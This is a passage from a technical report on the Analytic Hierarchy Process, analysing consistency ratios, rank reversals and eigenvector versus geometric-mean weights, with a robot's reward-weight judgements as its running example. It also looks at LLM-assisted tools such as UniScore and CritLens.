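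Some errors leave no misfit. For example, a bias towards safety in every comparison leaves none because a different set of weights reproduces it exactly. The table shows what happens to the robot when its three judgements change in different ways.

| Change to the robot's judgements | Safety : speed | Safety : energy | Speed : energy | CR | Weight ratio, safety to speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
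| None | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.0036 | 2.82 |
| One safety judgement times 2/3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0.0053 | 2.15 |
| Both safety judgements times 2/3 | 2 | 3.33 | 2 | 0.0036 | 1.88 |
| Both safety judgements times 1/9 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 2 | 0.0036 | 0.31 |
| Changes that cancel in every row | 4.5 | 3.33 | 3 | 0.21 | 2.82 |

Multiplying both safety judgements by 2/3 cuts the weight ratio by a third but does not change the CR. A factor of 1/9 makes safety the least important goal, and the CR is still the same. In the last row, the CR is twice the limit, although all three weights are the same as before.

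Any set of log-changes t_ij is the sum of two parts, and each of these cases contains only one of them. The first part has the form x_i − x_j, where x_i is the average of row i. It changes the weights without adding misfit. In the second part, every row sums to zero, so it adds misfit but leaves geometric-mean weights unchanged. The same holds to a first approximation for eigenvector weights when the judgements are nearly consistent. The CR therefore responds only to the part of the error that does not change the weights.

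The consistency ratio can still provide indirect evidence about errors in the weights. If the errors in the judgements are independent and equally large, both parts come from the same source, so a small misfit suggests a small error in the weights. Let s be the standard deviation of the log errors. Fitting the weights uses n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 degrees of freedom in the judgements and leaves (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 for the misfit, so the expected CI is about s²(n − 2)/(2n). For the robot's designer, this gives s = 0.105, or errors of about 11%.

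With three criteria, however, this estimate rests on a single disagreement: one answer was 5 where the other two implied 6. A much less careful designer, with normally distributed errors and an s of 0.5, would get a CR at least as low as the robot's about one time in six. With eight criteria, the estimate is much more reliable because it rests on 21 possible disagreements. So although comparing only a few elements may improve the judgements, it makes the CR a weaker test of them.

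Saaty's revised house matrix, which has eight criteria, gives a firmer estimate of s. The matrix passes with a CR of 0.083, yet s is roughly 0.56, so a typical judgement would be wrong by a factor of about 1.7. Averaging reduces the error in the weights, but under the same assumptions about one weight ratio in twenty would still be off by a factor of more than 1.7.

### Weights that contradict the order of the judgements

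Some faults in the weights are visible even if the true weights are unknown. Bana e Costa and Vansnick propose a condition of order preservation. If a decision-maker prefers i to j and k to l, and judges the first preference to be stronger, then w_i should be greater than w_j, w_k greater than w_l, and w_i/w_j greater than w_k/w_l. They require this only where some set of weights can satisfy it.

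One of their examples has four elements and a CR of 0.05. The eigenvector weights are 0.533, 0.287, 0.139 and 0.041. An alternative set, 0.48, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.04, satisfies the condition.

| Pair | Judgement | Ratio of eigenvector weights | Ratio of alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 9.5 | 13 | 12 |
| 2 to 4 | 6.5 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 to 4 | 5 | 3.39 | 4 |
| 1 to 3 | 4 | 3.83 | 3 |
| 2 to 3 | 3 | 2.06 | 2 |
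| 1 to 2 | 2.5 | 1.86 | 1.5 |

The decision-maker judges that element 3 dominates element 4 more strongly (5) than element 1 dominates element 3 (4). The eigenvector weights reverse this order, with ratios of 3.39 and 3.83. If these were reward weights, the agent's exchange rates would contradict the designer's explicit ordering, yet the judgements would pass the consistency check. Geometric-mean weights also reverse the order, with ratios of 3.37 and 3.89. Bana e Costa and Vansnick extend their criticism to every method that does not require weights to preserve the order of the judgements.

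Korhonen (2008), in *Setting “Condition of Order Preservation” Requirements for the Priority Vector Estimate*, replies that the condition considers only direct judgements. In an inconsistent matrix, the other entries also carry information about the same pair, and he sees no reason to trust one direct answer over several indirect ones. His argument fits this example well. The direct judgement of element 3 against element 4 is 5, but the indirect estimates are 9.5/4 = 2.4 through element 1 and 6.5/3 = 2.2 through element 2. The eigenvector lowers the 5 because both indirect estimates are smaller. The alternative weights preserve the order but fit the judgements worse overall, with a sum of squared misfits about a third larger.

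Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009) take the same position in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*. They argue that only consistent judgements guarantee the condition, and that imposing it on inconsistent ones ignores indirect dominance, which the eigenvector captures. They also object that imposing it changes the judgements without asking the decision-maker. That objection is less convincing, since Bana e Costa and Vansnick want the analyst to discuss conflicts with the decision-maker before proposing any weights. The national products test supports Saaty's side better, because its weights are close to the measured values even though they violate the condition five times. A violation therefore does not show that weights are inaccurate.

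These replies are a stronger defence of the eigenvector than of the CR. Bana e Costa and Vansnick give another example, with five elements, in which no weights can preserve the order of the judgements. Element 1 is judged 5 against element 3, and element 2 is judged 3 against element 4, so to preserve the order w1/w3 must exceed w2/w4. Element 3 is judged 3 against element 4, and element 1 is judged 2 against element 2, so w3/w4 must exceed w1/w2. Multiplying the two inequalities gives w1/w4 > w1/w4, which is impossible. This matrix has a CR of 0.03, lower than in any of their three examples where order-preserving weights exist, which are the only ones Korhonen discusses.

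### Large contradictions in a good average

Because the CI is an average, many small inconsistencies can mask a few large ones. Ishizaka and Siraj show this with a matrix of five elements, a to e, and a CR of 0.07. The decision-maker judges b to be twice as good as a, and b and e to be equal, which implies that a is half as good as e. But the decision-maker also judges a to be four times as good as e, which is eight times the implied value.

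The eigenvector ranks a first, with a weight of 0.341 against 0.313 for b, although the direct judgement favours b. Over 90% of the squared misfit comes from the three judgements among a, b and e. The other seven fit well enough to bring the average under the limit.

Ishizaka and Siraj doubt that such a contradiction exists in the decision-maker's mind, and they want the software to point it out. Their algorithm compares each new answer with the value that earlier answers imply. They chose the tolerances so that about three quarters of simulated matrices would stay below a CR of 0.1, so the local test also depends on the conventional limit. With five elements the tolerance is 57.3%, so an answer of 4 is accepted if the implied value lies between about 1.7 and 6.3, and the implied value of 1/2 would trigger a warning.

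A warning from the consistency ratio does not show which judgement is wrong. Here the indirect comparisons of a with b through c, d and e give ratios of 1.5, 1.25 and 4, all in favour of a. The direct judgement of b over a may therefore be the mistake, and the eigenvector's ranking of a above b may be correct, but only the decision-maker can confirm this.

### Matrices that pass by construction

Some recent systems use software to make the judgements or to correct them automatically. In those systems, a CR below 0.1 is more informative about the software than about the weights.

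Bang, Kim and Min (2026) compute the whole matrix from data in *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System*. Their system, UniScore, rates texts such as product reviews. A small language model scores two groups of texts, such as reviews with many helpful votes and reviews with few, on each criterion. For criterion i, a distance d_i between 0 and 1 measures how differently the two groups score. If d_i is at least d_j, the entry a_ij is 1 + 8(d_i − d_j). The principal eigenvector of the matrix gives the size of the weights.

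Bang and colleagues write that this construction "enforces consistency by design", but acknowledge that it does not preserve exact transitivity. Distances of 1, 0.5 and 0, for example, produce entries of 5, 5 and 9, the matrix that failed above with a CR of 0.11. In practice their matrices passed easily, with a highest CR of 0.0389 over 300 random samples of reviews.

This result is weak evidence that the weights are right. An error in d_i shifts every comparison involving criterion i in the same direction, so it is close to the kind of shared error that leaves no misfit. With distances of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, for example, the first weight is 2.22 times the second, and the CR is 0.024. If an error in the language model's scores lowers the first distance to 0.5, the ratio of the weights falls to 1.62, and the CR improves to 0.011. The spread of the weights over the 300 samples would have measured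 their stability directly, but the consistency check covers only the CR. Bang and colleagues have better evidence from unseen software reviews, where the rank correlation of their scores with helpful votes was 0.43, compared with 0.38 for linear regression on the same criteria.

*CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps people choose products or hotels from customer reviews. The tool starts from pairwise judgements, which a language model proposes along with the criteria, and repairs them. When a user drags a weight to a new value, the tool divides the new weights by one another and rounds the ratios to Saaty's scale. It then searches for the closest matrix on that scale with a CR of at most 0.1, measuring closeness by squared changes in the logarithms of the entries. It calculates the final weights by logarithmic least squares, which is equivalent to the geometric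 mean.

Wu and colleagues tested the repair on 117 matrices that GPT-5.2 generated for 20 decisions. Before repair, 67 passed (57.3%), and the mean CR was 0.105. Afterwards, all passed, with a mean of 0.007 and a maximum of 0.037. These values are so far below the limit that the program probably did more than correct the inconsistent entries. Filling the matrices with rounded ratios of weights would explain the result, because such ratios are already nearly consistent.

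The experiment reports only the CR, which anyone can lower without improving the weights. Replacing the robot's judgements of 3, 5 and 2 with the ratios of its own weights, 2.82, 5.31 and 1.88, reduces the CR to zero without changing the weights. A correction that changes the weights needs a justification besides a lower CR, such as the agreement of the person whose preferences the weights represent. Ishizaka and Siraj cite experiments in which people preferred the weights from their original, inconsistent matrix to those from an artificially corrected one.

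To find a better value for a suspicious judgement, Saaty removes it and its reciprocal from the matrix, adds one to each of the two corresponding diagonal entries, and computes the eigenvector of the result. The ratio of the two items' weights is the value that the remaining judgements support. In the house example it was 1/2.2, which he rounded to 1/2. The family then decides whether to move towards this value, as far as they find reasonable, or to keep their answer and reconsider a different judgement. If they cannot reach an acceptable CR with judgements they believe in, Saaty advises them to learn more before deciding.

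CritLens also offers a manual mode, which shows direct and indirect comparisons side by side. A management professor used it in a case study to reduce one CR from 0.183 to 0.080 in three steps. The professor looked at the contradiction and chose what to change, so the new judgements contained information that an automatic repair cannot supply.

### What a pass and a failure mean for the designer

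A pass is good evidence that the judgements contain no large entry errors. If the robot's designer had entered any one of the three judgements as its reciprocal, such as 1/3 instead of 3 for safety against speed, the CR would have been at least 0.157. A pass is weaker evidence when there are more criteria, as the five-element matrix shows, so the designer should also look at the largest individual misfits.

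The evidence also depends on how the designer arrived at the answers. Someone who calculates safety against energy by multiplying the other two judgements will always get a CR of zero, because the third answer provides no independent check. The same problem arises when software displays the implied value before the designer answers. Even with independent answers, a pass cannot rule out a bias that affects all of them, such as a tendency to overrate safety.

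A failure means that the judgements, as entered, cannot all be exact ratios on one scale. The cause may be a slip, the upper limit of 9 or, as in the rubrics of Yang and colleagues, a rule that records every preference with the same strength. The weights may still be right, since errors that cancel within each row raise the CR without changing the weights. After a failure, the designer should therefore recheck particular answers and change only those that no longer seem right.

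## When a small change reverses the order of the weights

Small errors in a designer's judgements can change the order of the weights as well as their exact values. The robot's weights put safety first, speed second and energy last, and that order held at both extremes of the one-step errors tried earlier. But another combination of one-step errors makes speed and energy tie. Suppose the designer answers 4 for safety against speed, 4 for safety against energy and 1 for speed against energy. The rows for speed and energy then both have a product of 1/4, so the weights are 0.667 for safety and 0.167 each for speed and energy. Any further change in the same direction puts energy ahead of speed.

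Decision analysts call such a swap a rank reversal, but they also use the term for two other problems. In the first, the decision-maker prefers i to j in a direct comparison, but the method gives j the larger weight. *Rank Reversals in Efficient Vectors for Pairwise Comparisons* (Furtado and Johnson, 2026) uses the term in this sense, which this report calls a pair reversal. In the second, the order of two options changes when someone adds or removes a third.

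### How large an error the order can withstand

Suppose that criterion i outweighs criterion j. Their weights swap when ln(w_i/w_j) falls below zero. By the averaging rule, a log-change of t in the judgement a_ij alone moves this log-ratio by 2t/n, so the two weights tie when the judgement falls by a factor of

(w_i/w_j)^(n/2)

If every judgement may be wrong, the log-ratio can move by up to 2t(n − 1)/n. In the worst case, the weights tie when each judgement is off by a factor of only

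(w_i/w_j)^(n/(2(n − 1)))

Like the averaging rule itself, both margins are only approximate for eigenvector weights with four or more criteria.

The table shows the margins between neighbouring weights for five criteria with weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 and perfectly consistent judgements. The last column assumes independent, normally distributed log-errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, which means a judgement is typically off by a factor of about 1.35.

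| Pair of weights | Ratio | Factor needed in the direct judgement alone | Factor needed in all judgements together | Chance of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.25 | 1.20 | 1.58 | 1.12 | 17% |
| 0.25 and 0.20 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.15 | 12% |
| 0.20 and 0.15 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.20 | 6% |
| 0.15 and 0.10 | 1.50 | 2.76 | 1.29 | 2% |

The logarithm of the ratio between the top two weights is 0.18. The random-error formula gives this log-ratio a standard deviation of 0.3 × √(2/5) = 0.19, so the two weights swap places if the error is at least 0.96 standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about 17% of the time. The chance that the order changes somewhere in the list is about 35%.

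A single judgement has to be very wrong to swap the order of the weights. The judgement between the top two criteria starts at 1.2 and must fall to 0.76 to produce a tie, which means the designer now considers the second criterion 1.3 times as important as the first. When the judgement is between 1 and 0.76, the designer rates the second criterion as more important, but the first still has the larger weight because the weights also depend on indirect comparisons through the other criteria. This mismatch is a pair reversal, and it appears before the weights swap.

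A judgement that compares one of the top two criteria with a third has half as much influence on the ratio of their weights, so it would have to change by a factor of 1.2^5, or about 2.5, to reverse their order.

Farkas and Rózsa treat the order in the consistent matrix as the true one and show that an error in one judgement can reverse it. They draw the harsh conclusion that AHP is not an adequate tool if the judgements contain even the slightest inconsistency. But the usual check can easily miss a swap. By their exact formula, the two weights in the five-criterion example tie when the judgement changes by a factor of 1.57, and the consistency ratio (CR) is then only about 0.006.

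A slight error in a judgement can reverse the order of two weights only if they were already nearly equal. With five criteria, a 5% error in one judgement reverses the order of the two criteria it compares only if their weights are within about 2% of each other. A designer has little reason to rely on the order of two weights that close.

For the robot, energy would overtake speed if the judgement of speed against energy fell from 2 to below 0.77, and speed would overtake safety if the judgement of safety against speed fell from 3 to below 0.63. If all three judgements are wrong in the worst directions, energy catches up with speed when each is off by a factor of 1.61, and speed catches up with safety when each is off by a factor of 2.18.

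### The likeliest order and the nearest swap

These margins show when a reversal could happen, but not how likely it is. Saaty and Vargas (1987), in *Uncertainty and rank order in the analytic hierarchy process*, let the decision-maker give an interval for each judgement instead of a single number. They drew a value uniformly at random from each interval, computed the eigenvector, and repeated this many times. From the results they estimated the probability that two options exchange ranks, and used those probabilities to calculate the chance that an option changes rank at all.

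The two probabilities can differ considerably. In the five-criterion example with log-errors of 0.3, the second criterion swaps with the first 17% of the time and with the third 12% of the time. Its chance of changing rank is about 28%, the highest of the five, because it has a close neighbour on either side.

Intervals also show how cautious the worst case is. If each of the ten judgements may be off by up to a factor of 1.5 in either direction, with the errors spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the top two criteria swap about 11% of the time. If every error favoured a swap, errors of a factor of just 1.12 would be enough.

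Stam and Duarte Silva (1997), in *Stochastic judgments in the AHP*, later developed confidence intervals as well as point estimates for the probability of a rank reversal. They point out that whether a ranking based on single values is stable depends on the nature of the uncertainty. *A probabilistic study of preference structures in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (1993) covers how many rankings a matrix of intervals allows and which of them is the most likely. If each of the robot's judgements may be one step off, the intervals allow only one strict ranking, because speed and energy tie at only one corner (4, 4 and 1) and never swap.

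All these probabilities depend on an assumed distribution of errors, which a designer can rarely check. Faramondi and colleagues (2023) avoid that assumption by using optimisation to find the smallest changes in the judgements that alter the ranking. They offer the result as a complement to measures of inconsistency.

For geometric-mean weights, we can find the nearest swap by hand, but it depends on how we measure the size of a change. If only the largest error counts, the smallest change that produces a tie is the factor for all judgements together, such as 1.12 for the top pair in the table. Another natural measure is the sum of the squared log-changes, which is smallest when each log-change is proportional to the judgement's influence on ln(w_i/w_j). The direct judgement then falls by a factor of w_i/w_j, and each judgement that compares i or j with a third criterion moves by the square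 root of that factor.

In the five-criterion example, the judgement between the top two criteria falls from 1.2 to 1, and the six judgements that compare either of them with one of the other three criteria change by about 10%. The result is the matrix a designer would write if they gave the top two equal weights. Both the original matrix and the new one are perfectly consistent, so the CR is zero for both.

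By this measure, the robot's nearest tie occurs when the judgements change from 3, 5 and 2 to 4.12, 3.64 and 1.06. The CR stays at 0.0036. A designer who could easily imagine giving the new judgements should not treat the order of speed and energy as settled.

### Raising a judgement can lower a weight

So far, changing a judgement in favour of a criterion has always increased that criterion's weight. This must happen near consistency, because under the averaging rule raising a_ij increases both w_i and its ratio to every other weight. The geometric-mean method guarantees the same at any level of inconsistency, because raising a_ij increases the product of row i, decreases that of row j and leaves the other products unchanged.

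The eigenvector method violates two requirements defined by Csató and Petróczy (2020) in *On the monotonicity of the eigenvector method*. Rank monotonicity requires that raising a judgement in favour of criterion i never push i below a criterion that it previously matched or outranked. Weight monotonicity requires that the same change never lower the weight of i after rescaling. The mathematician Edmund Landau found a violation of weight monotonicity in 1914, when he studied the division of prizes in tournaments, but his example was not a reciprocal matrix.

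Csató and Petróczy demonstrate both violations with one matrix of six criteria, where x is the judgement of criterion 1 against criterion 2. The last two columns show the eigenvector weights for x = 0.3 and x = 0.5.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Weight, x = 0.3 | Weight, x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x | 8 | 1/9 | 1/4 | 1/9 | 0.0696 | 0.0695 |
| 2 | 1/x | 1 | 1/5 | 1/9 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.055 | 0.045 |
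| 3 | 1/8 | 5 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/7 | 0.053 | 0.049 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 0.509 | 0.519 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1/7 | 1 | 1/9 | 0.0691 | 0.0699 |
| 6 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 1/8 | 9 | 1 | 0.244 | 0.247 |

When the decision-maker raises x from 0.3 to 0.5, the weight of criterion 1 falls slightly and drops below that of criterion 5, even though the new judgement is more favourable to criterion 1 and no judgement about criterion 5 has changed.

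Csató and Petróczy say that violations of weight monotonicity are hard to explain in general, because every weight depends on all the others. In this matrix, however, much of the effect comes from three judgements that form a circle. Criterion 1 is judged 8 times as important as criterion 3, criterion 3 is judged 5 times as important as criterion 2, and, when x is 0.3, criterion 2 is judged 3.3 times as important as criterion 1.

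Raising x lowers the weight of criterion 2. Criterion 3 gets more than half of its weight through its comparison with criterion 2, so it loses weight too. Criterion 1 gets about 70% of its weight through criterion 3 and less than 3% through criterion 2, so its indirect loss cancels its direct gain.

The change seems less perverse given that the direct judgement makes criterion 5 four times as important as criterion 1. The original weights reversed this pair, and the swap removes that reversal. The CR also falls, from about 0.45 to 0.40. Both values are far above the usual limit, so a designer who followed the standard advice would revise this matrix before computing weights from it.

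To find out how often such violations occur, Csató and Petróczy filled matrices at random from Saaty's scale, raised each entry above the diagonal by one step in turn, and compared the weights before and after. With four criteria, they could check all 17^6 (about 24 million) possible matrices, and they found no violation. With three criteria, no violation can occur because the eigenvector and geometric-mean weights are the same.

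For larger matrices, the results come from random samples of 5 to 10 million. The share of matrices with at least one violation of rank monotonicity rose from 0.47% with five criteria to 1.05% with ten. Violations of weight monotonicity were much rarer and affected at most 0.08% of matrices of any size. The share that violated rank monotonicity grew almost in proportion to the CR, but reached only about 2% for heavily inconsistent matrices. Weight monotonicity failed mostly at a CR of around 0.5.

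They found no violation of rank monotonicity at a CR below 0.2. This is limited evidence for large matrices, because random judgements rarely come close to consistency. Of 100 million random matrices with ten criteria, only 41,826 had a CR below 0.5. The averaging rule makes it plausible that violations disappear near consistency, but does not show that 0.2 is close enough for every matrix.

This is therefore a minor risk for reward weights. It cannot arise with three goals, and a designer with more goals can avoid it by keeping the CR low or using geometric means. Ordinary swaps are a greater concern because they can occur even when the CR is zero.

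### When every reasonable method gives the same order

The order can also depend on the method. Instead of saying how many times as important i is as j, a decision-maker could say how many times less important j is than i. Taking the reciprocal of each entry in the eigenvector of those answers gives an equally defensible set of weights. Bozóki and Csató give a matrix of four criteria, with a CR of about 0.0007, for which the two sets of weights rank the first and third criteria in opposite orders. Their weights are 0.15042 and 0.15037 in one set, and 0.15036 and 0.15049 in the other.

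Furtado and Johnson identify matrices for which such disagreements do not affect the order. They consider only efficient weights, those for which no others fit every judgement at least as well and at least one better. An inconsistent matrix has infinitely many efficient sets of weights, even when sets that differ only in scale count as one. The matrix is uniformly ordered if all these sets put the criteria in the same order. If no judgement between two different criteria is exactly 1, a matrix is uniformly ordered exactly when no efficient weights contain a pair reversal.

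With three criteria, weights are efficient when the ratio of any two lies between the direct judgement and the value implied by the other two judgements. For the robot, the ratio of safety to speed must lie between 2.5 and 3, speed to energy between 1.67 and 2, and safety to energy between 5 and 6. All three ranges lie above 1, so the robot's matrix is uniformly ordered.

Furtado and Johnson's example has four criteria and the judgements a_12 = 2, a_13 = 8, a_14 = 32, a_23 = 2, a_24 = 8 and a_34 = 2. The efficient weights are those in which each criterion has at least twice the weight of the next and the first has at most 32 times the weight of the last, so they all give the order 1, 2, 3, 4. This holds even though the matrix is inconsistent, with a CR of 0.045. For example, a_12 = 2 and a_23 = 2 imply that a_13 should be 4, but it is 8.

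Another of their matrices narrowly fails the test of uniform order. Its judgements are a_12 = 2, a_13 = 2, a_14 = 16, a_23 = 2, a_24 = 2 and a_34 = 2, which all favour the criterion with the lower number. Weights in the proportions 8, 4, 2 and 1 are efficient and match every preference. But 8, 2, 4 and 1 are also efficient, because they reproduce a_13 and a_24 exactly and the first weights do not, and they put the third criterion above the second. Few people would choose those weights, and the geometric mean gives the expected order. The test is therefore strict, since a matrix can fail it even when the common methods agree.

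The guarantee also holds for eigenvector weights, even though they are not always efficient. Every column of the matrix is a set of efficient weights, so in a uniformly ordered matrix all the columns have the same order. Because Aw = λmax·w, the eigenvector is a sum of these columns with positive coefficients, so it has that order too.

Pair reversals can occur even when a matrix has a low CR. If someone prefers i to j, j to k and k to i, any weights that differ from one another must contradict at least one of these preferences. Furtado and Johnson note that raising every judgement to a small enough positive power brings such a matrix arbitrarily close to consistency without changing the direction of any preference. A circle of weak preferences therefore forces a pair reversal even at a CR near zero.

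Uniform order compares different weights for the same judgements, so it protects the designer against an unlucky choice of method but not against wrong judgements. Although the robot's matrix is uniformly ordered, three one-step changes are enough to make speed and energy tie.

The same is true of Furtado and Johnson's example, where the eigenvector gives the first criterion 2.83 times the weight of the second. Suppose the judge had overrated the first criterion by a factor of 4 in every comparison. Without this bias, the ratio would be 0.71 and the second criterion would come first. Every efficient method would still rank the first criterion first when applied to the biased judgements.

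## Eigenvector weights compared with geometric-mean weights

With three goals, as for the robot, the eigenvector and the geometric mean give the same weights, but with four or more the weights can differ. Researchers have argued for decades about which method is right, and a designer may also hope that a doubtful judgement affects the weights less under one method than the other.

### Dominance along chains of comparisons

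Saaty argues that the eigenvector is the only acceptable choice because it accounts for dominance along chains of comparisons. If criterion i is 3 times as important as criterion k, and k is 2 times as important as criterion j, the chain from i through k to j has a strength of 6. Squaring the comparison matrix adds up the strengths of all two-step chains between each pair of criteria, and the m-th power does the same for m-step chains. The sum of row i in the m-th power is therefore the total strength of all m-step chains that start at i. As m grows, these row sums, scaled to add up to one, converge to the eigenvector weights.

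The table shows this for Bozóki and Csató's matrix of four criteria, with judgements a_12 = 2, a_13 = 4, a_14 = 7, a_23 = 3, a_24 = 2 and a_34 = 3.

| Weights from | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step chains (row sums) | 0.517 | 0.240 | 0.169 | 0.073 |
| Two-step chains | 0.513 | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Three-step chains | 0.516 | 0.264 | 0.141 | 0.080 |
| Chains of unlimited length (eigenvector) | 0.516 | 0.263 | 0.142 | 0.079 |
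| Geometric means of the rows | 0.531 | 0.255 | 0.137 | 0.076 |

Plain row sums ignore longer chains of comparisons, and including those chains lowers the third weight from 0.169 to 0.142. In a consistent matrix, including them doesn't change the weights, because every power of the matrix is a multiple of the matrix itself.

But the argument does not work against geometric means. Suppose we take the geometric mean of the strengths of all k-step chains starting at i, instead of their sum. The logarithm of a chain's strength is the sum of the logarithms of its judgements. On average, the first step contributes the mean logarithm of row i, and each later step contributes the mean logarithm of the whole matrix, which is zero because ln a_ij and ln a_ji cancel. Chains of every length therefore give the same weights as the geometric means of the rows.

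The underlying disagreement is whether to add or multiply the strengths of chains. Saaty takes addition from graph theory, where the powers of a matrix count the paths between points. But judgements are ratios, and adding ratios favours the large ones. For example, two chains with strengths of 8 and 1/8 are equally strong evidence in opposite directions. Their geometric mean is 1, but their ordinary average is about 4.

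Saaty also objects that there are infinitely many ways to measure the distance between weights and judgements, and that they can give contradictory priorities. His example is a matrix comparing three elements, for which least squares and the geometric mean rank different elements first. With three elements, however, the geometric mean gives the same weights as the eigenvector, so the example only counts against least squares.

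Another of his objections concerns a later step, in which the decision-maker combines each option's scores across criteria. Suppose three options earn 200, 300 and 500 dollars on one criterion and 150, 50 and 100 dollars on another. The first two tie at 350 dollars, but multiplying the weighted scores instead of adding them gives priorities of 0.256 and 0.272. This is a good reason to add the components of a reward, but the designer does that anyway, whichever method produced the weights.

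The dominance argument also matters only for moderately inconsistent judgements. All the methods give the same weights when judgements are consistent, and Saaty himself calls priorities from strongly inconsistent judgements meaningless.

### Why the two methods differ

The eigenvector and the geometric mean agree to first order near consistency, so their difference comes from the next term. Let g_i be the geometric-mean weights, and let m_ij be the logarithm of a_ij divided by g_i/g_j. Each row of these misfits sums to zero. If we write the eigenvector weights as g_i·e^(x_i), the eigenvector equation becomes

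Σ_j e^(m_ij + x_j) = λmax·e^(x_i)

Replacing e^m with 1 + m + m²/2 and keeping terms up to second order gives

x_i = (1/2n)·Σ_j m_ij² + a constant

where the constant is the same for every criterion. Compared with the geometric mean, the eigenvector therefore gives more weight to criteria whose judgements fit badly with the others.

In the matrix above, the judgements about the first criterion fit almost perfectly. The judgements comparing the other three contradict one another, since a_23 = 3 and a_34 = 3 imply that a_24 should be 9, but it is 2. The eigenvector lowers the first weight by about 6% relative to each of the others, as the formula predicts.

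### Asking how much less important a criterion is

The designer could also ask how many times less important each criterion is than each of the others, and take reciprocals of the entries in the resulting eigenvector. Johnson, Beine and Wang (1979) first pointed out that these weights can differ from the usual ones, and saw no reason to think either set better.

Reversing the question changes the sign of every misfit but not the squares in the formula. Taking reciprocals at the end then changes the sign of x_i. Criteria with contradictory judgements therefore lose about as much weight in the reversed method as they gain in the usual one, and their geometric-mean weights lie about halfway between the two.

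Eigenvector and geometric-mean weights can order the criteria differently even when the matrix passes the consistency check. Bozóki and Csató give a matrix of five options with the judgements a_12 = 1, a_13 = 3, a_14 = 9, a_15 = 9, a_23 = 5, a_24 = 8, a_25 = 5, a_34 = 9, a_35 = 5 and a_45 = 1. Its consistency ratio (CR) is about 0.082.

| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector | 0.366 | 0.390 | 0.167 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
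| Eigenvector, reversed question | 0.406 | 0.364 | 0.151 | 0.034 | 0.044 |
| Geometric mean | 0.387 | 0.373 | 0.161 | 0.035 | 0.044 |

The decision-maker judges options 1 and 2 to be equal. The squared misfits in the second row are about eleven times as large as those in the first, so the usual eigenvector puts option 2 on top and the reversed one puts option 1 on top.

Such disagreements can occur even when the judgements are almost perfectly consistent. In the earlier example with a CR of about 0.0007, two criteria swap places, but their weights differ by only about 0.0001, so the swap has no practical importance.

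In *Right-left asymmetry of the eigenvector method*, Csató (2023) compared the usual eigenvector, the reversed eigenvector and the geometric mean more systematically, on each of 18 million simulated matrices with four to nine options. He drew true weights at random between 1 and 9, built the consistent matrix, and then shifted every judgement by a random amount of up to one, two or three steps on Saaty's scale. He generated a million matrices for each combination of size and maximum shift.

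For matrices with a CR below 0.1, the geometric mean was almost exactly midway between the two eigenvectors, as the formula predicts. In over 98% of these matrices, the usual eigenvector was at least as close to the geometric mean as to the reversed eigenvector. At first, the gap between the eigenvectors grew roughly in proportion to the CR. With five or more options, it peaked at a CR between about 0.2 and 0.4.

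Differences in the order were modest. With seven or more options and a CR of about 0.1, the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two eigenvectors was about 0.9, so they ordered about one pair in twenty differently. With seven options, that is about one of the 21 pairs.

In one of the simulation's extreme cases, a matrix of five options with a CR of 0.078, the two eigenvectors give exactly opposite rankings. But all the weights lie between 0.19 and 0.21, so a designer would be unlikely to rely on either ranking.

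Another matrix, with a CR of 0.099, is more worrying. The usual eigenvector gives the top two options weights of 0.381 and 0.332, while the reversed one gives 0.334 and 0.378. The geometric-mean weights are 0.368 and 0.351. This example contradicts Ishizaka and Lusti (2006), who concluded from a smaller simulation that only very close priorities change places.

### Stronger and weaker preferences

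The numbers on Saaty's scale are partly a convention. A designer who says "moderately more important" enters a 3, but on another scale the same words might correspond to a 2. Raising every judgement to the same power makes all preferences stronger or weaker without changing their direction.

Raising every judgement to the same positive power raises the ratio between any two geometric-mean weights to that power, which changes the weights but keeps their order. For example, squaring the robot's judgements raises the ratio of safety to speed from 2.82 to 7.97.

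With eigenvector weights, the order can change too. Bozóki and Csató illustrate this with a chess tournament in which each of six players plays all the others. A win counts as a judgement of p and a loss as 1/p. Players 1 and 3 have four wins each, players 2, 5 and 6 have two each, and player 4 has one, against player 1. For any p above 1, the geometric mean ranks the players by their number of wins.

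The eigenvector ranks player 4 last only if p is below about 3.5. At p = 2, player 4 has a weight of 0.132 and the three players with two wins have 0.143 each. At p = 5, player 4 has 0.130 and those three have 0.124 each.

This is the effect of dominance along chains, which has some appeal in chess because beating a strong player is more impressive than beating a weak one. But the result depends on p, which the players' results cannot determine. The reversal also requires very inconsistent judgements, with a CR above 0.5 where the order changes.

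A second example has seven players. At p = 2, the eigenvector ranks them in the same order as the geometric mean, apart from ties, and the CR is about 0.13. At p = 4, three pairs of players have changed places and the CR is 0.65.

The same effect appears in real data. Bozóki and Csató describe a scheme for dividing Formula One prize money among teams. It compares each pair of teams by the ratio of how often each one's cars finished ahead of the other's, raised to a power α. For the 2014 season, geometric-mean weights give Ferrari more than McLaren at every α. Eigenvector weights give McLaren more than Ferrari when α is above 0.11, and McLaren also overtakes Williams when α reaches about 1.5.

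In the language-model rubrics described earlier, Yang and colleagues enter every clear preference as the same ratio α and tune α for each benchmark. Even if the preferences stay the same, a new α could change which criteria count most with eigenvector weights, but not with geometric-mean weights.

### Weights that fit the judgements less well than they could

A set of weights is efficient if no other set fits every judgement at least as well and at least one judgement better. Geometric-mean weights are always efficient, but eigenvector weights sometimes are not. The eigenvector weights for the matrix of four criteria are inefficient, although the matrix has a consistency ratio (CR) of only 0.0741. Raising the first weight by 2.2% and rescaling gives 0.521, 0.260, 0.140 and 0.078, which fit at least one judgement better and none worse.

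| Pair | Judgement | Ratio of eigenvector weights | Ratio of better weights |
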